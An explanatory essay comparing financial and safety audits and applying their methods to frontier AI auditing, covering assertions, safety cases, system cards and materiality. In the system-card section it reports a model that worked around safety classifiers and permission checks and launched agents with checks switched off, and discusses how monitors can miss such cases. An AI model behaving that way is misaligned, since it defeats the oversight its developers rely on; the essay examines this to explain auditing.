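# Financial Audits and Safety Audits: What They Share, Where They Differ and What Carries Over to AI

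## What financial audits and safety audits are

An audit is an independent, systematic check of a claim or practice against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's financial statements, which formally report what the company earned, owns and owes. At many listed companies, the firm also examines internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch its own errors and fraud. In a safety audit, the auditor checks whether a plant, a product or the way a company manages safety meets safety criteria. Factories, food producers and airlines all undergo safety audits.

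Financial audits protect money, while safety audits protect people. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, reviewed both traditions and concluded that they differ in substance but share procedures and functions. In both, an auditor checks what managers claim, to reduce risk and to give others grounds for holding those managers to account. Lawmakers and researchers now want similar checks on the companies that build advanced AI.

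### Managers, auditors and the people who rely on them

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for professional accountants. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) and the companion framework, an engagement of this kind involves at least three parties. Management, or whoever else is responsible for the matter in question, vouches for a claim about it. An auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion about the claim. Users then rely on that conclusion, such as shareholders and lenders for a set of accounts, or workers and regulators for a refinery. Users can belong to the same company, as when a supervisory board wants a check on what the executive board has told it. Managers may use the report too, but if they are its only users, the work does not count as this kind of engagement. The auditor may still follow the same principles,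 but must then restrict the report to the managers.

Companies need auditors because managers know things about the business that other people don't. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1001*, one of its older standards, states that management has direct knowledge and control of a company's transactions, while the auditor knows only what the audit turns up. Shareholders know less than either. Managers also have reasons to make the figures look better than they are, since their pay and jobs can depend on them.

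A family living beside a chemical plant is in a worse position than a shareholder. The family cannot see whether anyone has tested the relief valves or trained the night shift, and if it distrusts the managers, it cannot reduce its risk by selling shares.

Careful companies suffer from this gap as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how responsible AI developers pay for safety work while less cautious rivals can make similar claims without spending as much. Economists call this adverse selection. An outside check that customers believe gives the careful company evidence of the work it paid for.

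### A financial audit from engagement to opinion

In the yearly audit of a company listed in the United States, management prepares the financial statements and the auditor examines them. *All About Auditors* (2002), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, defines the auditor as an independent accountant. The work starts before the auditor examines any records. The Center for Audit Quality's *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* describes how a firm first decides whether to accept a client. The later steps follow the framework of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB).

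1. The audit firm decides whether to take the job. It needs suitable criteria, a realistic prospect of getting the evidence, and staff who between them have the right skills. For an American company the criteria are Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the national rules for company accounts.
2. The auditors study the business and work out where a material misstatement is most likely. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts.
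3. They gather evidence. They inspect documents, watch staff carry out procedures, redo calculations, repeat some of the company's own checks, look for odd patterns in the figures and question employees. They also write to outsiders, such as banks, to confirm balances. Evidence from outside the company generally counts for more than evidence from within it, and a record that someone made at the time counts for more than a later recollection.
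4. They judge whether they have enough evidence and whether it is good enough. Where two sources conflict, they dig further. A larger quantity of weak evidence may not make up for its weakness.
5. The firm writes its opinion. In the ordinary case it states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. If the firm cannot honestly write that, it has to qualify the opinion, reverse it or decline to give one.

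The company then includes the report in its annual filing, where any investor can read it. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025) points out that auditors may also find errors before the filing, in time for management to correct them.

### The same steps at a chemical plant

A federal rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations), covers American plants that handle large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. It usually applies to a site with 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid in one place. The employer must analyse the hazards of each process, write operating procedures, train the operators, and inspect and test the equipment. It must also audit its own compliance every three years (Chemical Processing, *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes*, 2022). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration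 (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has published guidance on how to do these audits. The steps closely match those an accountant follows in a financial audit.

1. The employer chooses a trained person or a team. One knowledgeable person may be enough for a small plant. A large one may need specialists in process chemistry, instruments, electrical hazards, maintenance and emergency planning. Whoever leads should know auditing technique and be impartial towards the facility.
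2. The team plans the audit. It turns each section of the rule into a checklist, settles the schedule and the methods of verification, and picks samples large enough to give some confidence about the plant as a whole.
3. It gathers evidence by reading documents, walking the plant and interviewing staff at every level. For training, the team reads the written programme, asks operators about their emergency duties and watches whether they follow the work-permit procedures. For equipment, it can use the records that the rule demands for every test, with the date, the tester's name, the serial number and the result, and go and find the valve in question.
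4. It compares what people do with what the documents prescribe. The team writes down the deficiencies and also the parts of the system that work, so that later auditors have a baseline.
5. It reports to the employer, who plans the repairs, follows them up and documents them. OSHA counts this corrective action among the most important parts of the audit.

An accountant who joined the plant team would recognise nearly all of this. But in a financial audit, management has already made a formal statement, and the auditor judges that statement. At the plant there may be no such statement, so the team itself measures the plant against the rule. The IAASB calls the first arrangement an attestation engagement. The plant audit looks more like what it calls a direct engagement.

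The other difference is who receives the result. A financial auditor writes for investors, while the plant's auditors write primarily for the employer, so the third party is less prominent in the safety audit. The federal rule gives employees and their representatives, but not the plant's neighbours, a right to see the hazard analyses and other information the employer must compile.

Investors read accounts of a past year, though they use them to guess at the next one. People near a plant care almost entirely about what happens next, and an auditor can tell them less about that than they might expect. Under the IAASB's framework, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers the period of the audit and does not extend to whether the process will keep working.

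| | Financial audit | Safety audit of a plant |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Management's statements about the past year | Equipment, procedures and what staff do |
| Criteria | Accounting rules common to many companies | Safety law, engineering codes, the company's own policies |
| Error that matters | One that could change an investor's decision | One that could lead to someone getting hurt |
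| Typical evidence | Records, recalculation, confirmation from banks and others | Records, a walk round the plant, interviews |
| Auditor | Independent accounting firm | Person or team that the employer selects, possibly its own staff |
| Main readers | Investors | The employer, then workers and regulators |
| Result | Published opinion | List of deficiencies to correct |
| Usual interval | One year | Three years under the US rule |

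### Assurance, inspection, certification and evaluation

Several other words turn up near "audit", and writers do not always keep them apart.

The most confusing term is "assurance". The IAASB uses it to mean the confidence that an independent check gives to people who rely on a claim, and an audit is one way to provide it. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors test only selected items, use judgment and work with evidence that is more often persuasive than conclusive. It allows a positive opinion, such as that a company has complied with a certain law in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work and supports only a weaker statement, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company had not complied.

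In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define audits differently, contrasting them with assurance. They say an audit examines outcomes, mostly after a system is in use, and tends to be punitive, while assurance covers the processes behind those outcomes, continues through the system's life and aims at improvement. They trace this distinction to business accounting, but it fits poorly with the IAASB's standards, which treat an audit of financial statements as a type of assurance engagement, and with the many financial audits that also cover internal controls.

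An inspection is a direct look at a particular object or site. A technician who measures the wall of a pressure vessel for corrosion is inspecting it, and so is a government officer who checks a workplace against the law. OSHA has run a national programme of refinery inspections to verify compliance with the process safety rule. The programme's topics include the findings of compliance audits, so an inspector may be checking the work of earlier auditors as well as the refinery. The line between inspections and audits is not sharp. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to health care and counted government inspections of nursing homes as audits.

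A certificate is a statement that a product, a person or an organisation has met a standard. It may rest on an audit, on laboratory tests or on the maker's own declaration. Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, certifies consumer goods, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Under the European Union's CE marking, manufacturers may test their own products and declare that the products conform, but an accredited outside body must also review high-risk products.

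An investigation starts after something goes wrong, or nearly does, and works back to the causes, while an audit can be done without any such event. In its guidance on investigations, which also covers near misses, OSHA tells investigators to look for facts rather than blame.

The common word in AI is "evaluation", which Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. For example, a developer conducts an evaluation when it gives its model a set of hacking exercises and finds that the model solves a tenth of them. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the exercises as it described, whether the score supports the claim that the model is safe to release, and whether the developer followed its own release policy. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific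 claim of this kind.

Much of what is called an AI audit would not count as one in an older industry. In aerospace, according to Davis, Martin and Moon's *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), an audit requires independent outside auditors, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement, so that a requirement on the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. They found that such conditions are often missing in AI. They also screened more than 4,000 documents for audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Of the 58 documents that qualified, nearly two-thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one.

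Auditors can work inside or outside the company they audit. Many companies have an internal audit department, whose staff check governance, risk management and controls on the company's behalf. Mökander describes the role of external auditors as complementary to those of management and the internal auditors. Raji and colleagues classify audits as first-party, second-party or third-party. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer checks a supplier against a contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body is engaged to do the checking.

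They add a stricter test, which counts oversight as external only if the overseer has no employment or contract with the company. An accounting firm that signs a contract with the company it audits would fail this test, though accountants call it an external auditor. Independence evidently comes in degrees, so calling an auditor "external" does not show how independent it is.

### How the two practices grew

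The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and Roman auditors listened to accounts that people gave aloud. Through the Middle Ages, auditors checked the honesty of officials who handled money. Mökander dates the start of modern auditing to Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give investors audited accounts. By then, shareholders owned large companies that they did not run, and they needed some control over the professionals who did. Soon afterwards, accountants formed organisations that certified independent auditors.

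Brundage and colleagues link the rise of modern financial auditing to nineteenth-century cross-border investment, above all in United States railroads. Overseas investors had little chance of inspecting a railroad's books themselves, which increased the need for audits. For more than ninety years, US federal law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts.

Safety audits go back to the Industrial Revolution in Britain, where injury and death at work were common. Workers formed unions and demanded better conditions, and workplace audits became one way of holding employers to account. In other industries, safety requirements usually followed a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led to further requirements. Aviation standards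 rose sharply after an airliner crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress limited how far manufacturers could certify their own safety-critical systems.

Aviation also supplies an exception, because the industry's own leaders pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926. They believed that flying could not make money without federal safety standards. Nervous passengers could take the train, much as nervous investors can keep their money at home, so the industry had to win them over. Mill workers could not leave their jobs as easily, and their protection had to come through unions and laws.

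Financial auditing was also reformed after a disaster, the collapse of the energy company Enron. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and was meant to make the auditors of listed companies more independent and the companies' executives more answerable. Compulsory audits were by then nearly seventy years old in the United States. Unlike the drug laws of the 1930s, the Act responded to a case in which an audit had been done but had not protected investors.

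### Frontier AI auditing

In January 2026, Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and his many co-authors proposed audits of the leading AI companies, which they called frontier AI auditing. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. Third-party auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks would require deep and secure access to non-public information.

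Verification alone would be too easy to satisfy, because a developer that claimed only "we thought about safety before deploying this system" might pass. The proposal therefore also calls for evaluation against outside standards, which makes it similar to the plant audit. The audit would cover the whole company, including the products it sells, the models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and the way its managers make safety decisions. It would address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. The paper also grades audits by how much confidence they can support.

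The subject matter is therefore mostly that of a safety audit, but much of the design comes from accountancy. Brundage and colleagues treat the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, as the counterpart of the financial statements, and safety and security measures as the counterpart of internal controls. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, goes further and predicts in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. Mökander, writing three years earlier, thought the comparison useful up to a point, but warned that people who use an analogy can bring the assumptions of one field into another without examining them.

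According to Brundage and colleagues, AI audits that fully met the definition did not yet exist at the start of 2026. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and tested models at a single moment, and few looked at how the company ran. Political interest has since grown quickly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry schemes. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

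## The claims that are checked and the standards they are checked against

When managers publish accounts, they claim that the accounts present the company's finances fairly. Auditors can't test such a broad claim directly, so they break it into smaller claims about each item. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current American standard on audit evidence, managers make these smaller claims whether or not they spell them out. Accountants call them assertions and sort them into five kinds: existence (or occurrence, for transactions), completeness, rights and obligations, valuation, and presentation.

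### Inventory, assertion by assertion

Suppose a bicycle maker reports inventories of $40 million, meaning goods for sale and the materials to make them.

The bicycles must exist on the date of the balance sheet. The PCAOB's *AS 2510* ordinarily requires the auditor to be present when staff count the stock, because accounting records alone are not enough to establish how much a company holds. If an outside warehouse keeps some of the bicycles, the auditor ordinarily asks it to confirm the quantity in writing. If those bicycles make up a large share of the company's assets, the auditor takes further steps, such as watching a count at the warehouse.

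The figure must also be complete, including stock in transit and at other sites. An auditor tests existence by picking an entry on the stock list and looking for the bicycle, and tests completeness by picking a bicycle on the floor, or a delivery note, and looking for the entry. An auditor who worked only from the list would never find a shed that the list left out. The PCAOB's *AU Section 326 Evidential Matter* (1980), which is no longer in force, lists other tests, such as comparing stock levels with recent purchases, production and sales.

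Some bicycles in the building may belong to somebody else. For instance, a supplier may have left them there on consignment and expect payment only when they sell. The auditor reads paid invoices, contracts and consignment agreements to establish who owns the bicycles, and checks that the company has not counted any it has already billed to customers.

Valuation depends on the accounting rules. Many countries outside the United States use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 2 Inventories* (2026), a company states its stock at cost or net realisable value, whichever is lower. Net realisable value is the estimated selling price minus the estimated costs of finishing and selling the goods. Suppose the bicycle maker also resells helmets. It bought 100 at $50 each, then 100 more at $60 each, and has sold 100. If it assumes that it sold the oldest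 helmets first, the remaining stock cost $6,000. If it uses a weighted average, the remaining stock cost $5,500. IFRS permits either method. But if the company now expects to sell the helmets for $58 each and spend $5 on each sale, it has to write the stock down to $5,300 under either method.

American rules also allow a company to assume that the newest helmets were sold first, but IFRS does not. Under that assumption, the remaining 100 cost $5,000, so the company has nothing to write down. The same helmets can be valued at $5,300 or $5,000, and an auditor must know which rules apply before calling either figure correct.

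The auditor can check the purchase prices against invoices and redo the arithmetic. The selling price of $58 is a guess about the future, so the auditor looks at how fast the helmets are selling, asks sales staff about unwanted stock and examines sales made after year-end.

Lastly, the inventory has to appear on the balance sheet under current assets, which the company expects to use up or turn into cash within about a year.

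### Relief valves and safe plants

A relief valve keeps a vessel from bursting by opening when the pressure gets too high. Suppose a plant manager tells an auditor that a technician tested every relief valve in March and that all of them passed. The auditor can break this claim into parts in much the same way as the claim about the inventory.

| Assertion | Question about the valves | One way to check |
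|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Did the tests take place in March? | Read the test records and match their serial numbers to valves in the plant |
| Completeness | Did the technician miss any valve? | Pick valves while walking round the plant and look for their records |
| Rights and obligations | Who has to test the valves on a leased vessel? | Read the lease |
| Valuation | Did each valve open at the correct pressure? | Compare the readings with the design figures and check the gauge |
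| Presentation | Did any valve on the "passed" list fail first and pass only after a repair? | Compare the summary with the technician's original notes |

Assertions about rights and obligations matter less in a safety audit than in a financial audit. This is not a serious problem, because the PCAOB lets even financial auditors use different assertions if those are sufficient to identify what could be materially wrong.

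"The plant is safe to run" is a much harder claim to audit. It is a forecast, and a plant whose valve records are all accurate could still explode. It also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, since every chemical plant has some chance of an accident. Completeness is a serious problem too. An accountant can use purchase records and delivery notes to find missing stock, but a safety auditor has no equivalent records for hazards that nobody has thought of.

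### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy requires. In an adequacy assessment, someone judges whether what the company does is enough to keep risk acceptable. A plant that tests its relief valves every five years, as its policy requires, would pass a compliance audit on that policy. It would still be dangerous if one valve handled a corrosive liquid that could jam it within two years.

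Brundage and colleagues recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to flaws in the reactor's design as well as to human errors and violations of the operating rules. A compliance audit might have caught the violations, but finding the design flaws would have required asking whether the reactor was safe even when operators followed the rules.

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a similar complaint about AI companies. It warns that their safety practices may be out of proportion to the risk or unrelated to it. A developer can underestimate a danger by ignoring what a malicious person stands to gain, or overestimate it by ignoring the practical obstacles to causing harm. Checking whether the developer followed its procedures would not reveal either mistake.

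Auditors prefer compliance work partly because it lets them reach a definite answer. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) define audit criteria as observable conditions that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from the evidence. They cite the IAASB's ISAE 3000, under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. They want an audit to end in a result such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment, in their framework, can end in a more open result, such as a ranked list of dangers.

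Lam and colleagues developed their method on a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of automated tools employers use in hiring and promotion. From the law's text, they derived criteria for judging how a company had assessed its tool for disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group of applicants than for another. They have also carried out such audits. They recommend that the company test the tool and the auditor judge the quality of the testing, because auditors who run the tests may not judge their own work impartially.

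A question of adequacy can become a question of compliance. If engineers work out how often a valve that handles corrosive fluids needs testing, and a regulator writes that interval into law, an auditor can then simply check whether the plant follows it. The rule still depends on the engineers' judgment that the interval is adequate, and someone has to make that judgment again when the plant changes. For most of the severe risks from AI, no one has yet turned such judgments into rules that developers share.

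### Safety cases

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers argue for adequacy with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with the main claim and break it down until each part is small enough for evidence to support it. At the chemical plant, "the plant is safe to run" might depend partly on "no vessel will burst", which depends on working relief valves and on operators who shut the process down when an alarm sounds. The March test records then become evidence for one small part of the argument.

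Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the AI developer published in August, has a similar structure. Its part on misalignment, which means roughly that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, makes its argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to act without being noticed. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and it rests on four narrower claims about matters such as how Anthropic trained the models. Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". An accountant would recognise it as a completeness assertion about hazards, and it has the same weakness that completeness had at the plant.

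Numbering the claims makes it easier to see which ones new evidence affects. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for the release reports that Mythos 5.1 has somewhat stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic's earlier models, which bears directly on Claim 1. Anthropic concluded that the risk was still no higher than it had estimated in August. An auditor could ask which of the other claims that conclusion now depended on more heavily.

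Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to review arguments of this kind as well as the raw test results. The auditor can check the underlying evidence, test each step of the reasoning and look for hazards that the argument leaves out. These checks matter because the company writes the argument and has reasons to prefer evidence in its favour. But a sound argument that the risk is one in a million does not show that this risk is acceptable. Unless a law or standard fixes a limit, the auditor has no special authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

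### Forecasts in financial accounts

Financial auditors also deal with forecasts, as with the price of the helmets. A bank has to estimate how much borrowers will never repay. Companies report some investments at fair value, which is the price the investments would fetch in an orderly sale. If an investment has no market, the company may have to model that price from expected income. Auditors also judge whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business over roughly the next year.

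To check an accounting estimate, auditors evaluate whether the company's methods are appropriate, whether managers' assumptions are reasonable and whether the company's data are complete and accurate (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). They do not have to predict the outcome themselves. When an estimate comes from a specialist who works for the company, such as a property valuer, the PCAOB has auditors compare the specialist's important assumptions with market information, past experience and the assumptions behind the company's other estimates. Auditors also consider whether the company could have influenced the specialist.

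An auditor could examine a plant's hazard analysis or an AI developer's safety case in the same way, but the bank's forecast is easier to check. The bank may have decades of defaults to draw on, and more of its loans will be repaid or default within months. Accounting rules also define the quantity it has to estimate. A developer estimating the chance that its newest model will cause a catastrophe has no such history and no common definition of what to estimate. The difference is one of degree, since a bank that has just moved into an unfamiliar kind of lending is somewhere in between.

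### System cards as financial statements

Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to financial statements. The comparison works in one important respect, since managers prepare and publish both and an independent auditor could then verify them, but it is weaker in several other respects.

No common framework governs what goes into a system card. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that standardized, regular disclosure is more useful for accountability than disclosure in no standard form at the company's discretion. The figures in a company's accounts are also linked to one another. If the bicycle maker overstates its closing stock, it overstates its profit too, and both figures have to fit its purchases, sales and cash. The results in a system card lack such links, so a model's score on a virology test, for example, does not have to fit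 how often it refuses harmful requests.

Timing also differs, because accounts cover a fixed period, while a system card comes out with a model and may change afterwards. OpenAI (2026) keeps a change log for the card of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. On 22 September the company recorded that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. An auditor who signed an opinion on that card would have to state which version the opinion covered.

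Anthropic's risk report is a closer match for annual accounts. It covers all the company's models as of 15 July 2026 and gives an overall assessment. The company uses its system cards to explain how each new model changes that assessment, so they are more like the updates a listed company issues between annual reports.

Three claims from the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card show how far an auditor could get today.

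Anthropic states that its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, follows industry practice on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. This is mainly a claim of occurrence, and it has an agreed criterion because the Internet Engineering Task Force published a technical standard for these files in 2022. An auditor could compare a sample of the crawler's logs with the files on the sites it visited. The auditor would also need to check completeness, that is, whether the logs cover every crawler the company runs.

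Another claim concerns the model's behaviour inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic reports such cases in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). At that rate, ten million monitored completions could include almost 1,000 cases. This is a claim about valuation and completeness. The auditor could recalculate the rate, but the result also depends on how much use the company monitored and how many cases its monitor missed. If the monitor caught only half of them, the true rate would be twice as high. Developers also have no common definition of what to count as a case.

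The third claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low". Anthropic raised its estimate because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low". The closest financial-audit assertion is valuation, but the claim is a forecast, and no agreed criteria separate "very low" from "low". An auditor could check whether Anthropic had followed its own method and whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

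Of the three claims, the one with the firmest criterion has the least to do with catastrophe. Outside readers argue about the other two. When Anthropic released its next model in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new card at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His heading for the section on automated research accused the company of gaslighting its readers. Without an agreed threshold, an audit could narrow a dispute like that but probably could not end it.

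An auditor would also find a more ordinary problem in the September card. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic states that it ran all of them on the final snapshot, or saved version, of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several biological and chemical scores come from an earlier version without safeguards, because models with safeguards tend to refuse such tasks. The reason is sensible and disclosed, but a financial auditor would treat the conflict between the two passages as a presentation error and ask the company to correct the first.

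### Auditing a company against its own promises

Suppose one AI developer promises ten safety tests before each release and completes nine, while a rival promises one test and completes it. If auditors judge each company only against its own policy, the more careful developer fails and its rival passes, so both would learn to promise less.

Much of what AI companies now publish is open to this objection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that threshold, so an auditor who confirmed the result would be confirming it against OpenAI's definition. Companies can also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision may well be an improvement, but an auditor who checked only for compliance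 would have no basis for saying so.

Some criteria are easier for outsiders to interpret than others, even when the company chooses them. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a separate virology test with images, Anthropic compared the model's score of 0.58 with the human expert average of 0.221. Someone who has never seen the test can understand the comparison with experts, but an auditor would have to ask why Anthropic set the threshold for the other tasks at 0.80 rather than 0.70 or 0.90.

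Brundage and colleagues answer this objection by calling for outside standards, which can include informal best practices. In an appendix, they treat setting standards and auditing as separate jobs, so an auditor need not accept the company's policy as the only standard. They add that governments or industry could require companies to make meaningful claims in certain areas, so that auditors have something to check.

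This is a good answer where outside standards exist, but informal best practice is a weaker substitute. If every developer tests too little, the best of them may still test too little. Lam and colleagues also require criteria that anyone can read, which an auditor who relies on unwritten practice will find hard to provide. Accounting rules leave companies some choices, as with the helmets, but no company defines profit for itself in the accounts its auditor signs.

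According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the power to verify what the developers claim. In the report's view, California still has to work out how detailed the developers' frameworks should be.

### AI standards in late 2026

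AI companies have plenty of documents to follow. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG names several that call for transparency about AI systems, including a European law, an American government framework and guidance from a security organisation. *Model cards & system cards as audit evidence*, from the compliance software company Sprinto, explains how system cards can serve as evidence in audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

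| Document | What it offers an auditor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation manages its AI | Whether a particular frontier model is safe enough |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Voluntary guidance on finding and handling risks | How much risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Legal duties, and a way for developers to show they meet them | Much of the detail of each company's thresholds and tests |
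| Guidance from the Open Web Application Security Project | Known security weaknesses in AI applications | Most risks other than security |
| A developer's own framework | Specific promises and thresholds | Whether the promises are strong enough |

An auditor could use any of these, but none sets a standard for AI safety the way accounting rules set one for recording the price of a helmet. KPMG finds that most organisations still lack a uniform way to describe their AI systems, controls and risk measures. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standardisation in frontier AI assessment consisted of emerging norms, proposals and individually negotiated contracts. The new laws may bring some convergence. Anthropic, for instance, uses one framework to comply with both California's law and the European code.

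Some researchers have tried to standardise how evaluators report their work, which may be easier than agreeing on what counts as safe. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 25 earlier works on AI evaluations, proposes a checklist covering who the auditor was, what the evaluation included, which methods and access the auditor had, what protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Developers could add this information to their existing system cards. Readers could then compare evaluations more easily, though they would still not know what score is good enough.

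Writing more detailed standards has its own dangers. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits do harm by multiplying, contradicting one another and going out of date. Its example is ChatGPT, which gained a new underlying model and the ability to work with images within about a year, so an audit standard written for the original product would no longer have been enough. Other people also build tools around a model after its release, and these can create risks that nobody tested for.

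Accounting standards have had more time to settle. Standard-setters issued the international standard on inventories in 1975, replaced it in 1993 and revised it in 2003. According to the IFRS Foundation, they have made only minor amendments since. AI evaluations stop being useful much sooner. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work. It also called a test of political influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

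Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods, much as standard-setting bodies do in accounting. They want it to examine companies' development practices and safety culture as well as finished models. Frequent revision would make results harder to compare over time. For example, Anthropic's card reports that on a virology test updated with images, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the old version, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. Anthropic considered the differences too small to matter and published both sets of scores, much as a company that changes an accounting method shows its earlier figures on the new basis.

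## Materiality, sampling and the testing of rare failures

Once auditors have a claim and a standard to judge it against, they must decide how large an error matters and how much to check. Accountants have detailed methods for deciding both, and some of their arithmetic applies directly to safety tests. That arithmetic also shows why testing alone can seldom establish that a very rare failure is rare enough.

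### How large an error matters

An error is material if it could change an investor's decision. To judge this, auditors usually start with a percentage, often 5% of profit before tax. If a company barely breaks even, that is a tiny sum, so they may use something like 0.5% to 1% of revenue or total assets instead.

For a company that makes $140 million before tax, a 5% threshold means that errors matter once they reach $7 million across all the accounts. Small errors in different accounts can add up, so the auditor sets a lower limit, called the tolerable misstatement, for each large account. For receivables, the money that customers owe the company, the limit might be $5 million.

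By the late 1990s, some companies and auditors were using a percentage threshold alone to decide whether errors were material. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor judged the errors immaterial because no item was off by more than 5%. The SEC's staff accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

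In the staff's example, the errors also raised earnings per share by two cents. If the true figure was 50 cents and analysts expected 51, the errors would hide the company's failure to meet expectations. The staff listed other small errors that could be material, such as one that turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, triggers a manager's bonus or conceals an unlawful transaction. It also matters how precisely an amount can be measured. A company can add up its unpaid bills but has to estimate the cost of a lawsuit, so a $1 million error is harder to excuse in the bills.

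SEC staff treat intent as evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers who deliberately misstate profit by just under 5% presumably expect investors to care about the difference. Even an immaterial misstatement can be illegal if managers make it on purpose, because companies must keep books that are accurate in reasonable detail.

Safety auditors need a threshold based on harm to people, because financial materiality is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a refinery owner with $10 billion in yearly profit loses $100 million to an explosion that kills five people. The loss is only 1% of profit, and the faulty valve that caused the explosion may have cost $2,000.

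### The audit risk model

Materiality tells the auditor what size of error to look for, and the audit risk model helps decide how hard to look. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. It depends on three other risks:

- Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
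- Control risk is the risk that those controls will not prevent the error or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

Auditors often multiply them:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

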